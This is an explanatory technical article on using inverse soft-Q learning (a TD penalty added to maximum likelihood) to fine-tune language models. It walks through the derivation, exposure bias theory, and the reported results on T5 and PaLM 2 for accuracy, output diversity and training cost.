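# Imitating language with scalable inverse reinforcement learning instead of maximum likelihood

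## Fine-tuning a language model as imitation of examples

Developers usually teach a large language model a new task by training it to reproduce example answers piece by piece. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different training objective in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They adapted the objective from research on robots and game-playing programs that learn from demonstrations. It keeps the usual loss and adds a penalty that links each piece of text to the next. They reported small gains in task performance and larger gains in the variety of the model's answers.

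### Where fine-tuning sits

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its training usually has three stages, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial Wulfmeier co-wrote, describes. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues training on a far smaller set of demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers from an expert, usually a person and sometimes a stronger model. The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model that gives the preferred answers higher scores. They then train the language model on its own answers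 to raise their scores, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model.

Suppose the prompt is a news report about a town council that closed a bridge because inspectors found cracks. "Council closes bridge after inspection" and "Cracks force closure of town bridge" would be equally good summaries. An SFT dataset might contain one of them, or both from different writers. A preference dataset would instead contain a comparison, such as one between the first summary and a summary that gets the cause wrong. The 2024 paper is about SFT, where the model learns only from demonstrations.

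### Next-token prediction as behaviour cloning

Pretraining and SFT use the same loss. A model $\pi$ gives a sequence of tokens $x = (x_0, \dots, x_N)$ a probability by multiplying its predictions for each token in turn:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=0}^{N} \pi(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) looks for the model under which the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ are most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

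$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{i=0}^{N} \log \pi(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

If each word of the bridge summary is one token, the loss term for "after" depends only on the probability that the model gives to "after", given the report and the words "Council closes bridge". Later words don't affect this term. If the dataset contains both summaries equally often, the best model under MLE starts with "Council" half the time and "Cracks" the other half. If it contains only the first, MLE pushes all the probability towards "Council", so the model becomes less likely to produce the other summary, even though it is also good.

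The same procedure can be described as a series of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model, which gives each action a probability in each state. The dynamics, meaning the rule that leads from one state to the next, are unusually simple because the chosen token is just added to the end of the text. When a robot turns a wheel, by contrast, its next position is uncertain. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, illustrate this with "The color of the sky", to which the model appends "is" and then "blue". They find that the reward, which a normal decision problem includes, is missing. Writing a summary doesn't produce a score in the way that playing a game produces a winner.

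Imitation learning researchers have long used a simple method, behaviour cloning, when they have no reward. They record the expert's states and actions, then train a policy to predict the action from the state. With the logarithmic loss, this is exactly the MLE objective above.

### Do errors compound?

The standard complaint against behaviour cloning is that every prefix in training comes from a human writer, while in use the model continues its own text. If it once produces "Council closes cracks", that prefix is a state that no demonstration covers, so the loss never constrained what the model does there, and its next token may be worse still. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

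*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) gives a toy model of compounding errors in which a language model has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making a fatal error at each step. The chance that it has made no fatal error after $n$ tokens is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is about 37% for a 1% error rate and 100 tokens. Yann LeCun has used the same arithmetic to raise a general worry about language models. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that the formula is tight only when errors are independent, which they are not in a transformer that attends to its own earlier output. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) also provides some direct evidence against compounding. In its experiments, quality fell when models continued their own text, but the loss was limited and did not grow with the length of the prefix, because the models tended to recover.

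Theory has moved in both directions. Older analyses of behaviour cloning gave a shortfall in reward proportional to $RH/n$, where $H$ is the number of steps, $R$ the largest possible total reward and $n$ the number of demonstrations. If every step can earn up to one point, then $R = H$ and the shortfall grows with the square of the length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the logarithmic loss does better than this. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, they proved, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

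$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is expected total reward, $\pi^*$ the expert, $\hat\pi$ the trained policy and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that the learner can represent. $H$ does not appear because MLE on tokens is also MLE on whole sequences, so it limits the probability that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a sequence. That probability is the same whether the states come from the expert or the learner, so switching from human prefixes to the model's own adds no further error.

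The guarantee requires that the learner can represent the expert, that the same parameters serve every position in the text (as they do in a transformer), and that the total reward does not grow with length. Writers are also not deterministic, as the two bridge summaries show. For non-deterministic experts, Foster and colleagues proved a slower rate, with error shrinking as $1/\sqrt{n}$, though it still does not depend on $H$ when total reward is bounded. Zeng and colleagues point out that the guarantee also assumes exact minimisation of the loss, which nobody can promise for a neural network, and they know of no study of the effect of the remaining error.

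The answer changes without the first condition, when the learner cannot represent the target distribution. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. It measures error over whole sequences by the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Even when the best available model has an error of $\varepsilon^2$, MLE can produce a model with an error of order $\varepsilon^2 H$. In the worst case, any objective that adds up per-token losses must increase the error by a factor of order $H$. A different estimator avoids this increase in principle but is impractical to compute. It therefore matters a good deal whether the network is big enough for its data, which is reasonable to doubt for the models in the 2024 experiments, with 250 million to 3 billion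 parameters.

The good news can also fail when the demonstrations are noisy. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) considered an expert whose action at each step is replaced by a random one with probability $\eta$, while the learner must still match the clean expert. If the learner has only fixed demonstrations, the number it needs grows roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. At 5% noise and 100 steps, that factor is about 170. If the learner can instead ask the noisy expert what to do in states the learner has reached, the number grows only polynomially with $H$. Most methods below can at best sample the model's own text, with no expert to correct it.

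Exposure bias, then, is a plausible motive for replacing MLE, and a weaker one than the $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ formula makes it look.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses expert demonstrations to infer both a reward that the demonstrations maximise and a policy that maximises that reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and only the policy is learned. RLHF also learns a reward, but from comparisons between answers, whereas IRL needs only the expert's answers.

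Much of modern IRL amounts to distribution matching. Any policy visits some states more often than others, and with a discount factor $\gamma$ below one its state distribution is

$$\rho_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i P(s_i = s \mid \pi).$$

Multiplying by the policy gives a distribution over states and actions, $\mu_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\rho_\pi(s)$. The aim is to bring $\mu_\pi$ close to the expert's $\mu_E$. For one common measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Wulfmeier and colleagues split the objective in two:

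$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_E \,\|\, \mu_\pi) = \mathrm{KL}(\rho_E \,\|\, \rho_\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s))\big].$$

The second term is MLE on the expert's states, up to a constant and the discounting. The first term adds the goal that the policy should reach the same states as the expert, with the same frequency.

This adds less for text than it seems to. A state is just the prompt and the earlier tokens, so a model that matches those tokens has already matched the state. Cundy and Ermon showed that with this divergence, and no action that deletes a token, the whole objective reduces to MLE with less weight on later tokens. Any difference beyond this weighting must come from something else, such as another divergence or a richer set of actions. The 2024 paper uses another divergence, $\chi^2$.

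One more pair of definitions is needed. In "soft" reinforcement learning, a policy earns credit for reward and also for entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its choices. The soft Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future total of both after action $a$ in state $s$, and the soft value $V(s)$ is the expected total from state $s$ before any choice. For the best policy, with $s'$ as the next state,

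$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a'), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big).$$

Before the first word of the bridge summary, if "Council" and "Cracks" both have a Q-value of 2 and all other words contribute negligibly to $V$, then $V = \log(2e^2) \approx 2.69$ and each of the two words gets probability one half. With "Council" alone, $V$ would be 2, so having a second good first word adds 0.69.

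A language model already outputs a raw score for each token, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by the same exponential rule, so the logits can serve as Q-values. Rearranging the first equation gives $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$, so a set of Q-values also implies a reward for every token.

### From adversaries to a single function

Early attempts to go beyond MLE used generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real data. An image generator can learn from the discriminator's gradient because pixel values can change slightly, but tokens are discrete, so a text generator cannot use that gradient directly. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by treating generation as the decision process described above, with the discriminator's score as the reward. Because the discriminator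 could score only finished text, the method completed each partial sequence several times by sampling and averaged the scores. It also required pretraining the generator with MLE. *TextGAIL* (2020) applied generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the equivalent method from control research, to text. It treated the prompt as the state and the entire answer as one action, with a single reward at the end.

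Adversarial training is notoriously unstable because the policy and the reward keep changing in response to each other. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) avoided this by learning a single Q-function, which determines both the best policy and the reward. Their method, inverse soft-Q learning, replaces a nested search over two functions with one optimisation over Q. They tested it on control tasks and Atari games, and reported Atari scores three to seven times those of earlier methods with a third of the interaction.

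Chris Cundy and Stefano Ermon, who had both worked on IQ-Learn, then applied it to text in SequenceMatch. They trained their model on demonstrations and on its own samples, which they kept in a buffer and reused to save time. They also added a backspace action that lets the model delete the last word. Without it, a model that has written "Council closes cracks" cannot undo the mistake and may have no good continuation, however it was trained. To show the model how to use the backspace, they inserted random wrong tokens into the demonstrations, each followed by a deletion. On open-ended text, their fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.91 on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human text, against 0.85 for MLE. Another method, which penalises repetition during MLE training, reached 0.89, within the error bars. Diversity was the same as under MLE.

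Wulfmeier and colleagues kept the single Q-function but rearranged the objective so that MLE is a separate term alongside a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives back plain MLE. Their main version is offline, so it trains on the fixed demonstrations without sampling from the model, and it has no backspace. They updated all of the model's weights, whereas Cundy and Ermon had trained mainly small add-on modules called adapters. They also compared more methods, using two families of Google models, T5 and PaLM 2. The methods were MLE with and without an entropy bonus, GAIL, and both offline and online IQ-Learn.

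Training offline avoids the computation needed to generate text, but the model then gets no training on its own mistakes, which was the central concern about exposure bias. Any benefit from the penalty therefore has to come from human-written prefixes alone.

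## How inverse soft-Q learning becomes maximum likelihood plus a penalty

The objective that Wulfmeier and colleagues start from has no likelihood in it. It measures how far the model's distribution over states and actions, $\mu_\pi$, lies from the expert's, $\mu_E$, and subtracts a bonus for entropy:

$$\mathcal{J}(\pi) = D_f(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_E) - \lambda H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\log \pi(a \mid s)].$$

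The weight $\lambda$ sets how much entropy counts. $D_f$ is an f-divergence, a family that includes KL and $\chi^2$. Each member averages a convex function $f$, with $f(1)=0$, of the ratio between the two distributions:

$$D_f(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_E) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_E(s,a)}\right)\right].$$

The derivation removes two obstacles to computing this directly. Demonstrations are samples, so they don't give the expert's probability for a given token, and averages over $\mu_\pi$ require the model to generate text throughout training.

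### Bringing in a reward

Every well-behaved convex function is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, $f(t) = \max_u\,[ut - f^*(u)]$, where $f^*(u) = \max_t\,[ut - f(t)]$ is its convex conjugate. Put the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_E$ in place of $t$ and choose a separate $u$ for each state and action. Averaging $u\,\mu_\pi/\mu_E$ over the expert's distribution is the same as averaging $u$ over the model's, so the unknown ratio drops out. With $r = -u$,

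$$D_f(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_E) = \max_r \big\{-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[f^*(-r)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[r]\big\}.$$

The function $r$ behaves like a reward. For the $\chi^2$ divergence, the best $r$ is $2(1 - \mu_\pi/\mu_E)$. If the model starts its bridge summary with "Council" half as often as the expert does, the reward for that word is 1. If it does so twice as often, the reward is −2.

Training now involves an objective that is minimised over the policy and maximised over the reward. GAIL uses two networks to do this. Garg and colleagues showed that the objective has a saddle point, so we can swap the order of optimisation, first finding the best policy for a given reward and then searching over rewards.

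$$\max_r \big\{-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[f^*(-r)] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[r - \lambda \log \pi]\big\}$$

### Removing the inner search and the model's samples

The inner maximisation is a soft reinforcement learning problem, and its solution has a known form. The best policy for $r$ satisfies, in every state and for every action,

$$r(s,a) - \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = v(s) - \gamma v(s'),$$

where $v$ is the soft value with entropy weighted by $\lambda$. The inner maximum therefore equals the average of $v(s) - \gamma v(s')$ over text that the best policy writes.

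That average doesn't need samples from the model, because the terms telescope. Suppose a three-token text passes through states with values 3, 2 and 1 and ends with value 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The discounted sum is $(3 - 1.8) + 0.9(2 - 0.9) + 0.81(1 - 0) = 3$, which is the value of the first state. The values of the later states cancel, whichever tokens the text contains. The first state is the prompt, which is the same for the expert and the model, so the average over the expert's text equals the average over the model's.

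Garg and colleagues usually kept the value of the first state as an explicit term. Wulfmeier and colleagues instead averaged over all the expert's states and then used the equation above in reverse, replacing $v(s) - \gamma v(s')$ with $r - \lambda \log \pi$. The problem becomes

$$\max_r \mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[-f^*(-r) - r + \lambda \log \pi\big],$$

with $\pi$ the best policy for $r$. A log-likelihood on the demonstrations has appeared, and no term needs the model's own text.

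### The $\chi^2$ choice

The $\chi^2$ divergence has $f(t) = (t-1)^2$, whose conjugate is $f^*(u) = u^2/4 + u$. The linear terms then cancel in $-f^*(-r) - r = -r^2/4$, which leaves a squared reward to minimise alongside maximising the log-likelihood.

It remains to get rid of the search over rewards. A value function and a policy together determine a reward, $r = v(s) + \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma v(s')$, so training can search over those two directly. Writing $v = \lambda V$ and dividing the whole objective by $\lambda$ leaves a factor of $\lambda/4$ on the square. Absorbing the 1/4 into $\lambda$ gives the loss that Wulfmeier and colleagues minimise:

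$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\Big[\lambda\big(V(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2 - \log \pi(a \mid s)\Big].$$

The second term is MLE and the first is the TD penalty (for "temporal difference", because it compares values at successive steps).

The published derivation contains two slips that do not affect this last line. It prints the conjugate as $-t^2/4 + t$, but with that minus sign the loss would fall without limit as implicit rewards grew. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which builds on this derivation, lists the conjugate correctly. The 2024 paper also prints $\lambda$, the entropy weight, in place of the discount factor $\gamma$ in the soft-optimality equation and several nearby lines.

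The $\chi^2$ divergence was chosen partly for convenience. Garg and colleagues worked out which divergence each restriction on the reward produces: a squared penalty gives $\chi^2$, a bounded range gives total variation, and a smoothness limit gives the Wasserstein-1 distance. In their control experiments, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL uses, performed about as well as $\chi^2$.

### One training step

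The penalty can be computed using only the logits that a language model already produces. Wulfmeier and colleagues treat these logits as Q-values and compute $V$ as their log-sum-exp. Since $V(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a)$, the bracketed term in the penalty is the logit of the demonstrated token minus the discounted log-sum-exp of the logits at the next position. This term is the implicit reward, and the penalty pulls it towards zero on demonstrated tokens.

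Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the logits are (2, 1, 0) and the demonstration contains the first token. Then $V(s) = \log(e^2 + e + 1) \approx 2.408$, the token's log-probability is $2 - 2.408 = -0.408$, and the MLE loss is 0.408. If the next position has logits (1, 0, 0), then $V(s') \approx 1.551$. With $\gamma = 1$ the implicit reward is $2 - 1.551 = 0.449$, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalty is $0.5 \times 0.449^2 \approx 0.101$.

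If we now add 1 to every logit at the next position, all probabilities stay the same, and so does the MLE loss. But $V(s')$ rises to 2.551, the implicit reward falls to −0.551, and the penalty rises to 0.152. The penalty therefore constrains the overall level of the logits, which plain MLE leaves undetermined.

The level also affects how fast the model learns the demonstrated token. If the logits are free parameters, a small gradient step under MLE alone raises the token's log-probability by 0.180 times the step size. With the penalty, this factor is smaller when the implicit reward is positive (0.030 in the first case) and larger when it is negative (0.365 in the second).

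A pretrained model's logits can start at any level, so its initial $V$ values may be far off even when its probabilities are good. Wulfmeier and colleagues considered adding a KL term, or using separate outputs for the value and the relative merits of tokens, but found that they needed neither. They set the value of a finished text to zero, since learning it did not improve results. They also began with a short warm-up on pure MLE by setting $\lambda$ to zero.

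### How the penalty can spread probability

A small case shows how the loss could make outputs more varied. Suppose "Council" and "Cracks" are complete one-token answers to the same prompt, and "Council" appears three times as often in the data. Let $\gamma = 1$ and let $V$ take any value. The best $V$ is then the average of $-\log \pi$ over the demonstrations, and the penalty becomes $\lambda$ times the variance of the log-probabilities. If $p$ is the probability of "Council", the loss is

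$$\lambda \cdot \tfrac{3}{16}\Big(\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^2 - \tfrac{3}{4}\log p - \tfrac{1}{4}\log(1-p).$$

Minimising it gives the following probabilities. They are a calculation from the formula, and the 2024 paper does not report them.

| $\lambda$ | Best probability of the commoner answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.60 |

With a 1:1 split, the two log-probabilities are already equal under MLE, the variance is zero and nothing changes for any $\lambda$.

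The flattening is the original objective's entropy bonus in another form, but it differs from adding an entropy bonus to MLE. If the 1:1 case also has a third token that never appears in the data, MLE plus an entropy bonus of weight 0.5 gives that token a probability of about 6%. The TD penalty gives it zero probability, because it evens out probability only among answers that occur in the demonstrations. This is useful with a real vocabulary, where most of the tens of thousands of tokens are wrong at any given point.

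The example overstates the penalty's effect because its answers are short. If the two answers have ten tokens each and differ from the first token on, the intermediate values can spread the same discrepancy over ten steps, which makes the sum of the squares ten times smaller. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the best probability of the more common answer is then 0.73 instead of 0.64. For answers of a hundred tokens, it is almost 0.75.

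### Does the loss also match visited states?

In the KL split given earlier, the token term is MLE, and Wulfmeier and colleagues present the state term as what IRL adds to it. The state term does add something for a robot, since many routes can lead to the same place. But text forms a tree, in which exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each state.

Let $\kappa_i$ be the average KL divergence between the expert's and the model's next-token probabilities at position $i$ of the expert's text. The token term is $\sum_i (1-\gamma)\gamma^i \kappa_i$. By the chain rule for KL, the divergence between the two distributions over the first $n$ tokens is $\kappa_0 + \dots + \kappa_{n-1}$. Cundy and Ermon note that, without a backspace, a state at depth $n$ has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^n$ times its ordinary probability. The state term is therefore

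$$\sum_{n} (1-\gamma)\gamma^n \sum_{i<n} \kappa_i = \sum_i \gamma^{i+1}\kappa_i = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_i (1-\gamma)\gamma^i\kappa_i.$$

So the state term is the token term multiplied by a constant, which is 9 for $\gamma = 0.9$. Its gradient points in the same direction as the token term's, and it adds no separate information about visited states.

Other divergences can behave differently from KL. In Cundy and Ermon's toy model of compounding errors, the KL divergence is about $n\varepsilon$, so it keeps growing with the text length $n$. The $\chi^2$ expression, averaged over the single correct text, is $(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n)^2$, the squared probability that a generated text contains an error. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, KL rises from 1 at 100 tokens to 10 at 1,000, while the $\chi^2$ expression rises from 0.40 to almost exactly 1. The two therefore rank imperfect models differently,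 but they have the same optimum if the model can represent the expert exactly and there is no entropy bonus.

### How much can an offline penalty change?

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT and IQ-Learn have the same objective on text when $\gamma = 1$ and nothing penalises the reward. In the derivation above, removing the quadratic term makes the conjugate $f^*(u) = u$, so $-f^*(-r) - r$ vanishes and only the log-likelihood is left. Any offline gain of the 2024 method over SFT must therefore come from the quadratic term, not from learning a reward from demonstrations, since SFT does that too.

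Even the squared term may have no effect if the network can represent any function. If every prompt has a single demonstrated answer, the model can minimize both parts of the loss by giving that answer probability one and setting every $V$ along it to zero. The solution is then the same as under MLE.

Research on control tasks gives further grounds for doubt. ValueDice, another distribution-matching method, had outperformed behaviour cloning on simulated robots when both learned offline from one demonstration. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked how that was possible, given a proof that behaviour cloning is nearly minimax optimal offline, meaning that no method that sees only fixed demonstrations can do much better in the worst case. They pointed out that offline matching gives no guidance in states the demonstrations never reach. When they added weight decay, a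 standard penalty on large network weights, behaviour cloning nearly matched the expert, as ValueDice had.

IQ-Learn has had mixed results offline. Garg and colleagues reported strong results from as little as one demonstration. In *CEIL*, Liu, He and colleagues (2023) used it as a baseline on simulated robots and found that the version with an explicit first-state value overfitted offline and collapsed. They switched to the version averaged over expert data, which is the log-likelihood minus a reward penalty and so has the same form as the 2024 loss. This version still averaged only about 22 across twelve offline tasks, where 100 is expert level, while their own method averaged 97. However, robot actions are continuous, so $V$ has to be estimated, whereas a language model can compute it exactly from its logits.

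These objections are strong against the claim that the offline loss corrects exposure bias, but weaker against the claim that it helps at all. A worst-case bound doesn't rule out improvement on particular tasks, and the proofs in *Rethinking ValueDice* that link matching to behaviour cloning treat each state separately. A language model almost never sees the same long prefix twice and relies entirely on parameters shared between states. With limited data, many solutions fit well, and a penalty on those parameters can change which one training reaches. The penalty may also extend the flattening in the two-answer example to prompts that are similar but not identical.

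Wulfmeier and colleagues found some support for this on small subsets of XSUM, a dataset of news summaries, where MLE overfitted and the penalised loss did not. An entropy bonus did not give the same protection against overfitting. Weight decay would have been a more informative comparison, given its effect on behaviour cloning for robots.

Wang and colleagues tested a related $\chi^2$ loss on larger models. It scores whole answers and replaces the entropy bonus with a comparison to the pretrained model. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction following, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had a length-adjusted win rate of 5.1% after fine-tuning with this loss, compared with 6.3% after SFT. After further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model that started from the $\chi^2$ loss scored higher, at 20.1% compared with 19.4%. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral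 model showed the same pattern. The differences are small, but they suggest that such a penalty can matter more for later training than for the fine-tuned model itself.

To reach states outside the demonstrations, Wulfmeier and colleagues also derived an online variant, which mixes a share $\alpha$ of other text, usually the model's own samples with distribution $\mu_B$, into both sides of the divergence. With $\delta$ for the implicit reward and constants absorbed into $\lambda$, the loss becomes

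$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(1-\alpha)\mu_E + \alpha\mu_B}\big[\delta^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

so the penalty covers sampled text as well, while the likelihood term still uses only demonstrations.

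## What the experiments found on performance, diversity and cost

Wulfmeier and colleagues ran their 2024 experiments on small models. They fine-tuned three sizes of T5 (base, large and XL), in which one half of the network processes the prompt and the other half generates the answer, and Gecko, the smallest PaLM 2 model, which uses a single network for both. They trained T5 to write one-sentence summaries of news reports (XSUM) and to solve school maths problems (GSM8K). They trained PaLM 2 on GSM8K, summaries of Reddit posts (TLDR) and 285 million examples of English-to-German translation (WMT22).

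The T5 experiments, each run with three random seeds, compared plain MLE, MLE with an entropy bonus on each next-token prediction, GAIL, and MLE with the TD penalty at several values of λ. All the scores are low by later standards. T5 base solved roughly 6% to 13% of GSM8K problems with a calculator, depending on the loss and the amount of training data, and about half as many without one. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) reports about 95% for a 7-billion-parameter maths model after reinforcement learning. The 2024 results can therefore show which loss did better on a small model, but they give little indication of how large the difference would be on a strong one.

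### Measuring quality and variety

The performance measure is the share of correct final answers for GSM8K, ROUGE for summaries and BLEU for translations. ROUGE and BLEU both count the words and phrases that an output shares with a human-written reference. If the reference is "Council closes bridge after inspection", the summary "Cracks force closure of town bridge" scores badly because they share only the word "bridge". Nobody rated the outputs, so on three of the four datasets "better" means closer to the reference wording.

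Self-BLEU applies the same counting to the model's own outputs. It scores each output using the others as references, then averages the scores. "Council shuts bridge after inspection" shares four of its five words with the first summary above, so a model that produced these two would have a high Self-BLEU and low diversity.

A weakness of this measure is that bad text can be very diverse. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested several losses on short stories. One of them, λ-PR, lowered a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's Self-BLEU from 22.5 under MLE to 3.7, but the quality score from an AI judge fell from 4.8 to 2.5 out of 5.

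Wulfmeier and colleagues plotted performance against diversity. A model is on the "Pareto front" if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For example, a model with 12% accuracy and a Self-BLEU of 40 would beat one with 11% and 45, since a lower Self-BLEU means more diverse output. It would not beat a model with 13% and 50, which is more accurate but less diverse, so the choice between those two depends on what the developer needs.

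### T5: small gains in accuracy, larger ones in diversity

On both T5 tasks, the TD penalty improved performance slightly over MLE, more clearly on GSM8K than on XSUM, and produced larger gains in diversity. The bigger models performed better but produced more repetitive text, so the trade-off between performance and diversity matters more as models grow.

The entropy bonus was a much worse way to increase diversity. It sharply lowered MLE's accuracy on GSM8K, and on XSUM a bonus of weight 0.1 degraded the large model so much that its scores fell outside the plot. According to *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), this happens because the entropy term pushes the probability of an already very improbable token up more strongly than MLE pushes it down.

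A short calculation shows how bad this can get. Suppose only one next token is correct, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens (about the size of T5's) and the bonus has weight $w$. Under the best solution, each wrong token has the probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{-1/w - H},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the whole prediction. For $w = 0.05$ the wrong tokens together get less than 0.01%. For $w = 0.1$ they get about 17%, because $e^{-10}$ is tiny but there are 32,000 of them. A model that picks a wrong token 17% of the time has about a 3% chance of writing a 20-token summary without one. There is thus only a narrow range between a bonus that does almost nothing at such positions and one that wrecks the output.

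Real training stops well before this optimum. Li and colleagues tested three entropy bonus weights on Llama 3.1 8B, whose vocabulary is about four times larger, and found that 0.1 worked best. Their example of the resulting text was mostly readable but had fragments of code and foreign words in the middle of sentences. The TD penalty avoids this problem because it flattens the distribution only among answers that occur in the data.

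Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that the gains on GSM8K may also be due to a structure shared by the solutions, which a loss linking successive tokens can exploit better. They did not test this explanation separately.

### PaLM 2: better at low temperature

The PaLM 2 experiments compared MLE only with the penalised loss, using one λ per task and a range of sampling temperatures. The temperature divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities, so the model almost always picks its top token when the temperature is near zero and spreads its choices out as the temperature rises.

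The penalised model did better at low temperatures on all three tasks. Flattening a distribution without reordering its tokens doesn't change the top choice, so the penalty must also have changed which token came first, probably through its effect on the network's shared parameters. At lower accuracy, MLE still had some of the best trade-offs between accuracy and diversity, so a developer who wanted very varied output and would accept more errors had no clear reason to switch.

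The most detailed numbers come from WMT22, where Wulfmeier and colleagues tried many values of λ. The model decoded with beam search, which keeps several partial translations (here four) and extends the most probable ones. These are the results for offline training, with λ = 0 as plain MLE:

| λ | BLEU on development data | BLEU on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.92 | 32.34 |
| 0.05 | 29.14 | 34.84 |
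| 0.1 | 28.93 | 34.51 |
| 0.3 | 29.07 | 34.79 |
| 0.5 | 29.20 | 34.63 |
| 0.7 | 28.89 | 35.68 |
| 0.9 | 28.89 | 34.35 |
| 1.0 | 28.92 | 33.69 |

The fair way to choose λ is by development score, which gives λ = 0.5 and a test gain of 2.29 points. The largest test gain in the table is 3.34 points, at λ = 0.7, but that setting's development score was unremarkable, so its test score may be partly luck. The paper's text reports a gain of "up to +2.16", which matches neither figure. It equals the gap between plain MLE and the test score of 34.50 from the run with 10% sampled text that scored best on the development data.

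The table has no error bars, but the online runs give a rough estimate of the noise between runs. Sampled text enters the loss only through the penalty, so it should make no difference when λ is zero. The λ = 0 runs with 0%, 10% and 20% sampled text are therefore close to three repeats of MLE, and they scored 32.34, 32.77 and 32.31. A gain of 2.29 is about five times that spread, and all seven positive values of λ gave higher scores than all three MLE runs. This is the best evidence in the paper that the offline penalty improves task performance.

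Almost all of the gain appears at λ = 0.05, and larger values add little. This pattern looks more like a small amount of regularisation fixing a specific problem than an effect of flattening, which would probably grow with λ or peak at some value. The problem may be overfitting, which MLE showed on WMT22. The temperature comparison used early stopping on WMT22 for that reason, and used the latest checkpoints for TLDR and GSM8K.

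### Small datasets

MLE also overfitted on the small XSUM subsets mentioned earlier. Its score rose and then fell as training continued, while the penalised model's did not. On GSM8K, the penalty improved T5 base's performance with training sets of about 1,000 to 7,000 examples, and a larger λ worked slightly better on the larger sets.

A developer watching the XSUM curves would stop MLE training when performance peaked, so the gap at the end of training overstates the penalty's practical benefit. The penalty still makes the choice of stopping point less critical. Weight decay worked well for simulated robots but seems to help less with language models. Li and colleagues added it to MLE for Llama 3.1 and found no improvement in chat and only a slight one in code.

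Wulfmeier and colleagues report larger gains on datasets with longer answers and on smaller datasets, and connect this to compounding errors. But GSM8K has both longer answers and far fewer examples than XSUM, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of length from that of size. The experiments on data subsets isolate the effect of size, but no experiment does the same for length. The penalty's flattening effect should also fade as answers get longer. The better-supported explanation is therefore that smaller datasets give MLE too little data to generalise well.

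### What the methods cost

The offline method needs no generated text, so its extra cost is modest. These are the times in milliseconds for one training update, with the sampling time that online methods need on top:

| | T5 base | T5 large | T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| MLE with TD penalty (IQ-Learn) | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling, for online training | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

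The penalised update took 4% longer than MLE for the base model, 44% longer for large and 31% longer for XL. These figures may overstate how much the penalty slows the update, since Wulfmeier and colleagues note that the MLE batches were smaller than those of the other methods, which also contained sampled text.

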